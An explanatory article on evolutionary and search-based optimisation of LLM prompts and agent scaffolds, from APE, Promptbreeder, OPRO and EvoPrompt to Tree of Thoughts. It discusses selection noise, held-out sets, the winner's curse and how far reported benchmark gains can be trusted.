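# Evolutionary search over prompts and agent scaffolds, and the trouble with many candidates

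## What is searched and how candidates are scored

Evolutionary search over prompts and agent scaffolds is a family of methods for improving the text and software around a large language model without changing the model itself. A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text, and developers who build on one mostly change what they send it rather than its weights. For a long time they did this by hand, writing an instruction, looking at the mistakes and rewriting the instruction. The newer methods use a language model to do the rewriting. They produce many versions, called candidates or variants, test each on a limited number of tasks and keep those that score best. Producing more candidates makes it more likely that one of them is better than the original, but also that one scores higher without being better.

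### Prompts and scaffolds

A prompt is the text that a model receives before the material it has to work on. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into an instruction and optional worked examples. "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" is a complete prompt that an automatic search found in 2023 for school arithmetic.

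A scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a fixed model. Many 2026 papers call it a harness. The scaffold turns a model that only writes text into an agent, a system that acts, observes the result and acts again. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a very small scaffold. This scaffold gives the model a task and one tool, the command line, and runs the commands the model writes. The model reads the output and continues, for at most 300 turns. The scaffold keeps no memory after the task ends. Larger scaffolds have more to edit. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts the editable parts into four groups: what stays in the model's context, how the run proceeds and when it stops, how the model acts on its environment, and how the program checks the work before accepting it.

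Changing the prompt or scaffold can change what a model does even when its weights are fixed, because the weights assign probabilities to continuations of whatever text the model is given. The scaffold affects that text on every turn, since its code determines which earlier text stays in the model's context. It also determines which actions the model can take.

OpenAI found a clear case on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. The benchmark's standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that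 keeping the reasoning and summarizing old context instead of cutting it raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but ARC Prize, which organizes the benchmark, later measured a similar effect on a newer model. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's score at its highest effort setting as 62.7% when it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 98.6% when the scaffold preserves its reasoning and summarizes long conversations.

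The evidence on prompts is more mixed. In 2023 wording could make a large difference. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) lists PaLM 2-L's scores on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, which range from 59.0% to 83.9% depending on the prompting method. The prompt with the top score was little more than the word "SOLUTION". Wording still matters in some settings. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between a model's own knowledge and a tool's output, found that the rate at which a model kept its own answer varied by 7 to 15 percentage points across three phrasings of the same question.

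In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Each question was given under three quite different prompts: the bare question, an expert persona with a prescribed method, and a demand for a single letter. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts for any of the models. The strongest models scored close to 100% and had little room to improve, but the two small ones scored around 60% and had plenty. How much a search over prompts can gain therefore depends on the model and the task, and the developer does not know the gain before measuring it.

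### Propose, score, select, repeat

All the methods share one loop. It starts with a candidate that a person supplies or a language model drafts. A language model then proposes new candidates, the program scores them on tasks, and a selection rule determines which ones survive. The loop repeats until the budget runs out or the scores stop rising.

In a hypothetical round of evolutionary search, a developer wants a model to solve word problems and starts with prompt A. She runs it on some practice questions, collects the wrong answers, and asks a language model to read them and write four improved prompts. She then tests all five candidates on the same 20 new questions.

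| Candidate | Prompt | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Solve the problem. | 12 |
| B | Solve the problem and show your working. | 13 |
| C | List the quantities given, then solve step by step. | 15 |
| D | Answer with a number only. | 11 |
| E | Solve the problem, then check the result against the question. | 14 |

C scores highest, at 75%, compared with 60% for the prompt she began with. She can stop there or repeat the search with C as the new starting point.

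The score that decides such a contest is the candidate's fitness, or selection score. It stands in for a quantity that nobody can observe directly, the average result over all the tasks the prompt will ever meet. Write $s(c, x, \epsilon)$ for the score of candidate $c$ on task $x$, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, where $\epsilon$ stands for the randomness in the model's output. The aim, which *Turbo Harness* (2026) states in much this form for scaffolds, is the candidate with the highest expected score

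$$F(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon}\,[\,s(c, x, \epsilon)\,].$$

What the search has is an average over $n$ tasks with $m$ attempts at each:

$$\hat F(c) = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s(c, x_i, \epsilon_{ij}).$$

In the example, $n$ is 20 and $m$ is 1. Small values are common because scoring takes most of the compute. Scoring five prompts on 20 questions takes 100 model calls, and with an agent, each call becomes a run of perhaps dozens or hundreds of turns.

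The search loop doesn't have to be evolutionary. *Self-Harness* (2026), for example, keeps one current scaffold at a time. A model proposes edits to it, accepted edits go into the next version, and rejected edits go into a log. The current version is the incumbent, which a new candidate has to beat, and the sequence of versions that led to it is its lineage.

An evolutionary algorithm instead keeps a population of several candidates and makes new ones from those with high fitness. Mutation produces a child from one parent, here by having a language model rewrite it. Recombination, or crossover, combines two parents. Combining C and E in the table might produce "List the quantities given, solve step by step, then check the result against the question." Promptbreeder applies this scheme to prompts. Scoring a population takes more computation than scoring a single incumbent, but a candidate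 that is currently second best can still become the parent of a better one, which can't happen if the program has already discarded it.

The biological terms fit only loosely. Mutations in nature do not respond to the problem at hand, whereas a language model can read why the parent failed and try to fix that in its rewrite. In *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the scoring program returns error messages, execution records or even images along with the score, and the model that writes the next candidate reads them. Agrawal and colleagues think the process is more like an engineer's revisions than like blind variation. In this literature, "mutation" covers both informed and uninformed rewriting.

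### Searching for a reusable tool or for one answer

The same loop can search for a prompt or program that works on many later tasks, or for a solution to one particular task. Agrawal and colleagues call these two modes generalization and single-task search. The word-problem example is generalization, because the developer wants a prompt for thousands of later questions and uses the 20 in her test only to choose it. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of searching for an agent program that can solve unfamiliar ARC-AGI puzzles, which took Gemini Flash from 32.5% to 89.5%. Their example of single-task search is packing circles into a fixed space, where each candidate is a packing algorithm scored by the quality of its packing. They also describe an intermediate mode, in which related problems share one search but each gets its own solution. Tree of Thoughts, which generates and compares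 partial lines of reasoning on a single problem, also works at the level of one task, as does test-time scaling, which spends more computation on each task through repeated attempts or revisions without changing the prompt or scaffold.

Selection carries different risks when the search is for a solution to one task than when it is for a reusable prompt. If a program can measure a circle packing exactly, the best packing found is as good as its score, however many others the search discarded. A reusable prompt's score only estimates how well the prompt will do elsewhere. Single-task search loses its advantage when no exact check exists. In one of Wang and colleagues' set-ups, the model makes several attempts at a task and then has to pick the best itself, with no tests to run, so it can choose wrongly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the attempts.

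Some methods revise a scaffold, but only to solve one task. Whether the scaffold can be reused then hardly matters, and its success on that task is no evidence that it would help on another.

### Selection set and held-out set

A search for a reusable prompt or scaffold needs tasks for up to three purposes. The proposing model reads failures from the training tasks. The program scores candidates on the selection set to choose among them. The held-out set is used only to measure the result. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate examples for each purpose. It divides 100, 200 or 300 examples equally between finding failures and selecting prompts, so its selection sets contain 50 to 150 examples. It runs at most three rounds and uses separate test questions once, at the end. Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to divide. Wang and colleagues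 split the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for training, 10 for selection and 34 held out.

Published names for these sets are unreliable. Most papers call the selection set a validation set, which sounds like an independent check. Agrawal and colleagues describe their validation set as measuring generalization to unseen examples, but their formal objective maximizes the average score on that set. Shah and Kathrotia's system adopts a new scaffold only if it passes a test on what they call a "held-out validation split". Both sets influence which candidate survives, so they are selection sets in the sense used here, even if the proposing model never reads any of their tasks. Other designs use one set for two of the jobs. For example, Promptbreeder computes fitness on random batches of 100 questions from its training data.

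### Two sources of noise

Suppose the developer reruns prompt C, unchanged, on the same 20 questions and it gets 13 right instead of 15. Language models usually sample their output at random from the probabilities they compute, so they can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise. It persists even when many answers are averaged. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) scored one unchanged model three times on the 30 questions of a mathematics competition, with 32 answers per question each time, and got 32.5%, 33.5% and 34.0%. Agents' scores can vary more, because one different command early in a run can change everything that follows. Wang and colleagues average two runs for this reason, and still report the same starting scaffold with the same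 model, GPT-5.4 mini, at 59.4% in one comparison and 56.9% in another.

The other source is the choice of questions. If the developer had drawn a different 20, C might have scored 14 or 16, even if the model always answered each question the same way. Wang calls this data noise and illustrates it with 100 true-or-false questions, of which one model gets 50 right and another 52. A model that can answer half of all such questions will typically score about 5 above or below 50, depending on which 100 it gets, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better. Giving all candidates the same questions helps, because a hard set then lowers all their scores, but the set may still happen to suit one candidate's wording.

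Repeated answers reduce only the prediction noise. After a thousand runs of C on the same 20 questions, the developer would know almost exactly how well C does on those 20, but she would be as unsure as before about how closely they resemble the rest. Adding new questions reduces both kinds of noise. When Wang compared pairs of models on shared questions, prediction noise was usually the larger of the two, so repeats are often worthwhile.

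On Ku's law school questions, a search that scored prompts on a small sample would have gone wrong. On a first test of 77 questions, a small model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B, scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts, and the difference passed a conventional test of significance. The search would have chosen the third prompt, which led the first by 17 points. On the larger set of 1,037 questions, the scores were 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%, so the third prompt no longer led the first.

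The developer with the five prompts can compare A and C again on 200 held-out questions. Say C answers 132 correctly (66%) and A answers 122 (61%). C is still ahead, but by 5 points instead of the 15 on the selection set. Some of that drop could be bad luck, but she should have expected some of it because she picked C for having the highest of five noisy scores. A score picked that way tends to be too high, a bias known as the winner's curse.

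## Evolving prompts: Promptbreeder and its relatives

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), an early system that used a language model both to write candidate prompts and to answer the test questions used to choose between them. The model sees a few inputs with their correct outputs, such as pairs of animals with the larger one named, and guesses the instruction that links them. APE samples 50 guesses by default, then gives each one to a model along with other inputs and counts the correct answers. To save computation, it tries all the candidates on a small subset of questions first and tests only those that did well on more. With OpenAI's InstructGPT, the chosen instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks of a language benchmark.

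Zhou and colleagues also tried repeating the process. In each round, the program kept the best instructions, asked the model for variations with the same meaning, and scored those. The pool improved overall, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and the top instruction usually stayed the same. In a comparison on six tasks, repetition helped slightly where APE had done worse than humans and made little difference elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues left it off by default.

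The plateau could have come from the tasks or from the method. Some tasks were easy. In pluralizing nouns, for example, every instruction the best model wrote worked reasonably well, so another round could add little. But the method also produced variations that kept their parent's meaning, and these were unlikely to contain a new way of solving the problem. Fernando and colleagues, who presented Promptbreeder a year later partly as an answer to APE, blamed the plateau on a loss of variety in the pool. They built a system with many ways of making new prompts, including changing the instructions used to make them.

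### How Promptbreeder works

Promptbreeder evolves small bundles of text called units of evolution. A unit usually contains two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model that answers the questions receives the first task-prompt with the question and writes some working, then receives the second after the working and writes the final answer. This arrangement comes from Plan-and-Solve, a hand-written prompting method that has the model make a plan before it calculates. The mutation-prompt is an instruction for rewriting task-prompts. In the few-shot version, which puts worked examples before the question, a unit also contains two or three solutions that led to correct answers.

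A person supplies only a one-sentence description of the problem. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the description was "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". The program adds a random mutation-prompt from a list of 56 and a random "thinking style" from a list of 39. The model continues the combined text, and the continuation becomes a task-prompt. Thinking styles are general advice, such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?" The mutation-prompts range from plain requests for more detail to "Modify this instruction in a way that no self-respecting LLM would!" The first prompts for GSM8K were correspondingly varied. One was an instruction to convert the words into equations, another to draw a diagram, and another not to use words in the answer. The program repeats this procedure until it has 50 units.

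To measure a unit's fitness, the program runs its task-prompts on 100 questions drawn at random from the training set. It then holds a binary tournament, in which it compares the fitness of two units and replaces the loser with a mutated copy of the winner, so the population stays at 50. Each generation pairs off all the units, and a run lasts 20 to 40 generations, or 1,000 to 2,000 fitness evaluations. At 100 questions per evaluation and two model calls per question, a run takes 200,000 to 400,000 calls.

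With 100 questions per evaluation, the better unit often loses. If one unit would get 80% of all such questions right and another 76%, and each is scored on its own random batch, the worse one scores higher about a quarter of the time. A single wrong result does limited damage in a population of 50, because relatives of the overwritten prompt often remain in the population.

The basic mutation joins the mutation-prompt $M$ to the task-prompt $P$ and has the language model continue:

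$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P),$$

where the plus sign means placing one text after the other. Promptbreeder applies the same operation one level up. A hyper-mutation prompt $H$, joined to the mutation-prompt, yields a new mutation-prompt:

$$M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M).$$

Fernando and colleagues call the system self-referential because it changes its own method of making changes. The regress stops at $H$, a fixed prompt written by a person. Mutation-prompts have no fitness of their own. A mutation-prompt survives if the task-prompts in its unit win their contests, so selection favours good rewriting instructions only indirectly, through the prompts they produced.

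### The mutation operators

Each time the program makes a child, it picks an operator at random. Fernando and colleagues count nine operators in five classes, but they describe ten if crossover and the shuffling of worked examples are counted separately. The last column gives the share of children that scored higher than their parent in a run on GSM8K.

| Class | Operator | What the new prompt comes from | Beat the parent |
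|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mutation | Zero-order | The problem description and a request for 100 hints; the first hint becomes the prompt | 12% for the class |
| | First-order | The unit's mutation-prompt and task-prompt | |
| Estimation of distribution | Plain | A list of the population's prompts in random order | 10.7% |
| | Rank and index | The same list in order of fitness | 12.7% |
| | Lineage-based | Earlier best prompts from the unit's lineage, oldest first | 26% |
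| Hypermutation | Zero-order | A new mutation-prompt, made from the problem description and a random thinking style | 42% |
| | First-order | A new mutation-prompt, made from $H$ and the old one | 23% |
| Lamarckian | Working to prompt | A correct solution, from which the model infers the instruction | 6.3% |
| Crossover and shuffling | Prompt crossover | With a 10% chance, a task-prompt from another unit, usually a fit one | not given |
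| | Context shuffling | New correct solutions in place of old worked examples | not given |

The zero-order operators ignore the current task-prompt or mutation-prompt and go back to the problem description, so the search can recover when its prompts have drifted off the subject. The estimation-of-distribution operators show the model many prompts together so it can find patterns among them. The plain and rank-and-index versions also leave out near-duplicates to keep their lists varied. The Lamarckian operator is named after the biologist Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits acquired during their lives. It creates new prompts from what earlier prompts produced. As in APE, the model infers an instruction from examples, but here the examples are its own successful solutions.

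With the rank-and-index operator, the model tended to imitate the last prompt in the list, so Fernando and colleagues put the fittest prompts at the end. The model then copied the last prompt too closely. They got more variety by falsely telling it that the list ran from best to worst.

The percentages in the table are a poor guide to how often an operator truly improved a prompt. If parent and child are scored on different random batches of 100 questions, an exact copy of the parent would beat the parent's score almost half the time, or somewhat less often if the parent had a lucky batch. The 42% for zero-order hypermutation could therefore come from children that were no better than their parents on average. The low figures are more informative, because when only 6.3% of an operator's children score higher, most of them are probably worse.

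### One mutation of a GSM8K prompt

The prompts in this example come from the appendices of Fernando and colleagues' paper, which does not present them as a single chain. The scores and the final rewrite are invented.

Suppose the program picks two units, and one gets 71 of its 100 questions right while the other gets 64. The winner's first task-prompt, $P$, is "Solve the math word problem by breaking the problem into smaller, more manageable parts." It dates from the start of the run, and its wording probably comes from a thinking style about breaking problems down. The winner's mutation-prompt, $M$, is a request to explain an instruction as a good teacher would to a child.

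The program copies this unit and randomly selects first-order hypermutation. It places $H$, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction", before $M$, and the model writes a shorter version, $M'$: "Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child". The program then places $M'$ before $P$, and the model writes a new task-prompt, $P'$: "Split the story into small steps. Work out one step, then the next."

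The copy now holds $P'$ and $M'$, and the program writes it over the unit that scored 64. The program doesn't test $P'$ until its next evaluation, on a fresh batch of 100 questions. If $P'$ loses there, $M'$ disappears with it, even if $M'$ would have worked well on other prompts. If $P'$ wins, the program uses $M'$ for rewriting in the next generation.

### Results on PaLM 2-L

Fernando and colleagues ran Promptbreeder with PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, and compared its prompts with others on the same model. The scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly when the prompt contains no worked examples. For Plan-and-Solve, the table gives the better score of its two versions on each benchmark.

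| Benchmark | Plan-and-Solve | APE | OPRO | Promptbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 97.7 | 95.8 | – | 99.7 |
| SingleEq | 94.7 | 82.2 | – | 96.4 |
| AddSub | 74.4 | 72.2 | – | 87.8 |
| SVAMP | 86.3 | 73.0 | – | 90.2 |
| StrategyQA | 50.1 | 38.4 | – | 71.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.9 | 67.3 | – | 85.4 |
| AQuA-RAT | 40.2 | 45.7 | – | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 60.5 | 77.9 | 80.2 | 83.9 |

These scores are now of historical interest. PaLM 2-L had no training in following instructions, and the performance of such models depended so heavily on the prompt's wording that even "SOLUTION" could be the highest-scoring prompt on GSM8K.

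Even for 2023, the table doesn't show that evolution beats APE's simpler search. The APE column uses one fixed prompt, beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way", that Zhou and colleagues had found for InstructGPT on arithmetic. Nobody reran APE's search on PaLM 2-L for each benchmark, whereas Promptbreeder ran a separate search on every one. Plan-and-Solve also used a single general-purpose prompt, written by hand. Much of Promptbreeder's advantage may therefore come from fitting prompts to this model and these benchmarks, which another search method might also have done.

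OPRO, covered later in this history, is the fairer comparison because its prompt came from a search that used PaLM 2-L and GSM8K. Promptbreeder scores 3.7 points higher. With 1,319 test questions, a gap that large would seldom come from the choice of questions alone. But OPRO's score comes from its own experiments, which used a different set-up. Those experiments gave APE's prompt 58.8% on the same benchmark with the same model, while Promptbreeder's table gives it 77.9%. If the set-up can change one prompt's score by 19 points, a 3.7-point lead across different set-ups is weak evidence that either algorithm is better.

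Fernando and colleagues also reported that the fitness of Promptbreeder's prompts kept rising where APE had stalled. In their example, a task from APE's benchmark, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Fitness on the training questions rose considerably over 2,000 evaluations. On test questions, the few-shot version of Promptbreeder reached 65%, compared with 63% for APE, though the two used different models. Across the benchmark, Promptbreeder equalled or beat APE on 21 of the 24 tasks. One of the exceptions was rewriting sentences in a formal tone, where Promptbreeder scored 7% and APE scored 70%.

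### Did evolving the mutation-prompts help?

Fernando and colleagues tested each part by removing it in smaller runs of 10 units and 200 evaluations. Almost every removal lowered fitness. The largest loss usually came from starting all units with the plain problem description instead of prompts varied by thinking styles. This is stronger evidence for starting with varied prompts than for evolving the mutation-prompts, though removing hypermutation also lowered fitness in most cases.

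A separate test on ETHOS, a hate speech dataset, gave Promptbreeder only the description "Solve the Problem", and it reached 81.6%. With the proper task description, it had evolved a pair of long prompts that scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line human prompt. Removing the Lamarckian operator lowered the 81.6% score to 64.6%, and removing hypermutation together with the varied starting prompts and mutation-prompts lowered it to 68.7%. The Lamarckian operator had the worst record on GSM8K but was the most valuable one here, because correct solutions are the best remaining clue to the task when the description leaves it out.

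The GSM8K results support the self-referential idea less. The most successful mutation-prompt in a training run, which improved a task-prompt 24% of the time, was "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", which is one letter different from the handwritten hyper-mutation prompt $H$. GSM8K was also the only case in the removal experiments where a component did harm, as drawing the starting mutation-prompts at random from the list worked worse than giving every unit this same sentence. So on the benchmark that made Promptbreeder known, a simple handwritten request for improvement did at least as well as the evolved rewriting instructions.

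Fernando and colleagues name two larger limits. First, Promptbreeder changes the content of the prompts but not the procedure around them, so a unit always applies its two prompts in the same order and can't learn to use one only when a problem calls for it. Second, it invents new ways of making candidates but not of evaluating them, since the fitness function comes from outside and stays the same throughout. If 100 questions are too few, or reward something other than the intended skill, hypermutation can't correct that. Fernando and colleagues add that a model fed its own output can drift into irrelevance or get stuck repeating itself, which is part of the reason for the random thinking styles and the returns to the original description.

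### OPRO: a scored list in one prompt

Google DeepMind also published OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) in the same month as Promptbreeder, in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). OPRO replaces operators and lineages with one long prompt, the meta-prompt, which contains the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, three sample questions, and a request for a new prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. The model answers this request eight times per step. The program then scores the new prompts, updates the list and repeats, usually for 200 steps.

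*Revisiting OPRO* (2024), a study of the method's limits with small models, prints such a list for GSM8K. An empty prompt scores 40, "The answer is" scores 51 and "Let's solve the problem" scores 72. The model has to guess from examples like these how to write a better prompt. The method has no crossover step, but the model can draw on any of the 20 prompts when it writes a new one.

The search did better when the meta-prompt listed prompts from worst to best, included their scores, and showed sample questions, although ten questions worked no better than three. The finding on scores contradicts the experience of Fernando and colleagues, who left fitness values out of their lists because their model seemed unable to interpret them and copied entries instead. Both groups used models from the PaLM 2 family, so the difference may come from how they presented the scores.

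OPRO also provides a cleaner test of APE's decision to stop after one round. Yang and colleagues had the model write 50 prompts for GSM8K at once, without seeing any scores. The best was the starting prompt, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8% on the test set. After about the same number of prompts, written eight at a time, the repeated search found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%. This was one comparison on one very sensitive model, but it suggests that the plateau Zhou and colleagues saw does not always occur.

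OPRO scores prompts on a fixed sample of 3.5% of the GSM8K training questions, or about 260. A full run can compare some 1,600 prompts on this sample. Using the same questions for every prompt makes the comparisons fairer than Promptbreeder's random batches do, but the search can also adapt to the quirks of that one sample. Yang and colleagues set no separate validation questions aside and acknowledge that training accuracy was often 5 to 20% higher than test accuracy. They also list, for each pair of models, the prompt with the highest test accuracy, so their headline score of 80.2% comes from a prompt chosen partly by its score on the same test set.

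### EvoPrompt: fixed recipes for crossover

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) stays closer to textbook evolutionary algorithms. It starts with a population of prompts, some hand-written for the task and some generated by a language model. The model then carries out the steps of a known algorithm by following written instructions, which stay fixed throughout the search.

One version follows the genetic algorithm. The program picks two parents with probability proportional to their scores,

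$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j},$$

and asks the model to cross them over and then mutate the result. After making $N$ children, it keeps the best $N$ prompts among children and parents together. The formula favours good parents only weakly when scores are close. Among ten prompts spread evenly between 70% and 75%, the best has a 10.3% chance of selection and the worst 9.7%. It is no surprise, then, that choosing parents entirely at random cost Guo and colleagues little: the average over two tasks fell from 48.17 to 47.50.

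The other version imitates differential evolution, an algorithm for lists of numbers. It makes a new list $y$ from three existing ones,

$$y = a + F(b - c),$$

where $F$ is a scaling factor, and mixes $y$ with a fourth list. To do this with sentences, the model finds the parts in which two prompts differ, mutates only those parts, and combines them with the best current prompt. It then crosses the result with a base prompt, which the child replaces only if it scores higher. The reasoning is that wording shared by two surviving prompts is probably useful and deserves protection. On a test of whether sentences are subjective, restricting mutation to the differing parts gave 75.6%, compared with 69.9% when the model could change everything.

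On seven language tasks with the small model Alpaca-7B, differential evolution averaged 77.1%, the genetic version 76.3%, and hand-written instructions 71.1%. APE averaged 73.8% when Guo and colleagues reran it with populations of the same size. This comparison is more informative than Promptbreeder's because here APE searched for prompts for the model being tested.

Crossover relies on good parts of two prompts remaining good together, which isn't a safe assumption. Yang and colleagues found that PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% on GSM8K with "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", but only 49.4% with a sentence that combined the two. When they ran EvoPrompt on GSM8K from two generic prompts, both versions of it made the prompts worse. EvoPrompt's instructions include no sample questions, so the model has to learn the task from the parent prompts, which contained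 almost no information about it. The trial is weak evidence of how EvoPrompt performs with the larger population and task-specific starting prompts it was designed for, but it shows how much the method depends on them.

### What later optimizers kept

The prompt optimizers of 2025 and 2026 still have a language model write the candidates and keep those that score well. The main change is what the model reads before it writes. Promptbreeder's Lamarckian operator used only solutions that led to correct answers, and EvoPrompt showed the model only other prompts. Yang and colleagues tried putting wrongly answered questions into OPRO's meta-prompt and got about the same results as with randomly chosen questions. They concluded that the model could not work out from errors alone why a prompt had failed.

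Current methods are built around that diagnosis. *optimize_anything* uses error messages and execution records for it, and GEPA, a 2025 prompt optimizer, also has the model reflect on records of its attempts. Their closest ancestor is APO, another 2023 method, which Guo and colleagues used as a baseline. APO collects wrong answers, has the model analyse their causes and then revises the prompt to address them. This approach probably succeeded later because newer models are much better at explaining mistakes than PaLM 2 was.

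OPRO kept a written history of its best prompts, and later systems have adapted the idea. Self-Harness, for instance, logs the edits it has rejected. Some optimizers, including GEPA, still use populations and crossover, while others improve a single candidate. Newer work also optimizes the choice of scoring questions. Promptbreeder chose them at random and OPRO fixed them at the start, whereas *APEX* (2026) selects its data dynamically during prompt optimization.

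Promptbreeder's most original idea, evolving the mutation-prompts, has no obvious counterpart in these methods. It helped to get varied suggestions from a model that was given much the same text every time. A model that is shown different failures in each round has new material for its suggestions, even if the instruction to rewrite stays the same.

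## Selecting among reasoning steps: Tree of Thoughts

Promptbreeder and similar methods select prompts meant for many questions. Tree of Thoughts also generates many candidates and keeps those that score best, but its candidates are partial solutions to one problem, and the scores are a language model's ratings of them.

A language model writes from left to right and never deletes, so a bad step stays in the text and later steps build on it. Chain-of-thought prompting, which uses worked examples to get the model to write out its steps before answering, doesn't solve this, because the model still follows a single line of reasoning. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Tree of Thoughts* with a program that develops several lines of reasoning side by side, compares them before they are finished and drops the least promising.

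### Four design choices

A developer using the method must decide how to divide a solution into steps, how to generate candidate steps, how to judge partial solutions and in what order to search. Yao and colleagues made these choices by hand for three tasks. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24, using each number once. In the writing task, the model writes four paragraphs, each ending with a different given sentence. The third task is a 5×5 crossword.

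| | Game of 24 | Creative writing | Crossword |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | An equation | A plan, then the passage | A word |
| Generation | A proposed list | Independent samples | A proposed list |
| Judgement | A value for each | A vote | A value for each |
| Search | Breadth-first, keeping 5 | Breadth-first, keeping 1 | Depth-first |

A step, which Yao and colleagues call a thought, has to be small enough for the model to write several good and different ones, but large enough for a judge to tell whether it helps. A single word of an essay is too small to judge, and a whole book is too long to write well in one attempt.

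The program can generate steps by independently sampling the same prompt several times. This works for plans and paragraphs, because two samples are rarely the same. Independent samples of a step as short as "4 + 8 = 12" would often repeat each other, so the program instead asks for a list of possible next steps in one reply, which lets the model see what it has already proposed.

The judge is usually the same model with a different prompt. It can rate each partial solution separately, for instance as "sure", "likely" or "impossible", or compare them all and vote for the best. Voting suits tasks such as writing, where comparing two plans is easier than scoring either one.

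Breadth-first search advances all the surviving partial solutions by one step, then cuts the list. If $S'_t$ is the set of candidates after step $t$, $V(s)$ the judge's value for candidate $s$, and $b$ the breadth, the program keeps

$$S_t = \underset{S \subset S'_t,\; |S| = b}{\arg\max} \sum_{s \in S} V(s),$$

which is simply the $b$ candidates with the highest values. Depth-first search follows the most promising branch until it reaches a complete solution or the judge's value falls below a threshold. It then goes back to the previous step and tries another branch.

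### One puzzle, five branches

*Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) reports that any four numbers can form nearly 13,000 distinct expressions. The tree splits this choice into three small ones, since each equation replaces two numbers with one.

*Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a tutorial on Hugging Face, shows GPT-4's attempts at the puzzle 1 1 1 8. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model wrote 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 × 8 = 16, then 16 + 8 = 24, which uses the 8 twice. Asked instead to list first steps, the model proposed seven. The verdicts in the table are invented, but the scoring follows the original code, which asks the judge three times and counts "sure" as 20 points, "likely" as 1 and "impossible" as 0.001.

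| First step | Numbers left | Three verdicts | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 2 8 | sure, sure, likely | 41 | kept |
| 1 × 1, 8 ÷ 1, 8 × 1 and 1 × 8 | 1 1 8 | likely, impossible, impossible | 1.002 each | all four kept |
| 8 − 1 = 7 | 1 1 7 | impossible, three times | 0.003 | dropped |
| 8 + 1 = 9 | 1 1 9 | impossible, three times | 0.003 | dropped |

Of the five candidates kept, only 1 2 8 can still make 24. The other four all have the same numbers left, which can't make 24. The program treats them as separate candidates because different steps led to them, so a breadth of 5 covers only two different positions here.

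In the second round, the model expands all five. From 1 2 8 it proposed six steps, which leave the pairs 3 8, 2 7, 1 6, 1 4 and 2 8 (reached in two ways). The judge can now check a pair by trying every operation on it, so 3 8 should get three "sure" verdicts and 60 points. The other four places go to pairs such as 2 8 and 2 7, none of which can make 24. In the third round, the model reaches 24 with 3 × 8, and a last prompt combines the three equations into one expression, (1 + 1 + 1) × 8.

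*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes that the method uses a lot of computation for each answer. Even in this small puzzle, the first round requires 21 verdicts, three on each of the seven steps.

### What GPT-4 solved in 2023

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles, numbers 901 to 1,000 in a list of 1,362 ranked by how hard people find them. They calculated the cost of three of the methods at the prices of the time. The table's cost for self-consistency covers the 100 chains it needs.

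| Method | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% | – |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% | – |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0% | $0.47 |
| Direct answer, any of 100 correct | 33% | $0.13 |
| Chain of thought, any of 100 correct | 49% | $0.47 |
| Tree, breadth 1 | 45% | – |
| Tree, breadth 5 | 74% | $0.74 |

Self-consistency is an older method that samples many complete chains of thought and returns the most frequent final answer. It needs no judge, and it works well on arithmetic questions, where correct chains reach the same answer and incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. In Game of 24, correct chains are usually too rare to produce the most frequent answer. With 100 chains sampled per puzzle, at least one was right for 49% of the puzzles, but the most common answer was right for only 9%.

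GPT-4's chance of solving a puzzle with a single chain also varied greatly from puzzle to puzzle. If the chance were 4% on every puzzle, 100 chains would include a correct one about 98% of the time. The actual figure was 49%, so on many puzzles a single chain must have almost never succeeded. About 60% of the chains went wrong in the first equation, and the tree helps at this step because it tries several first equations before committing to one.

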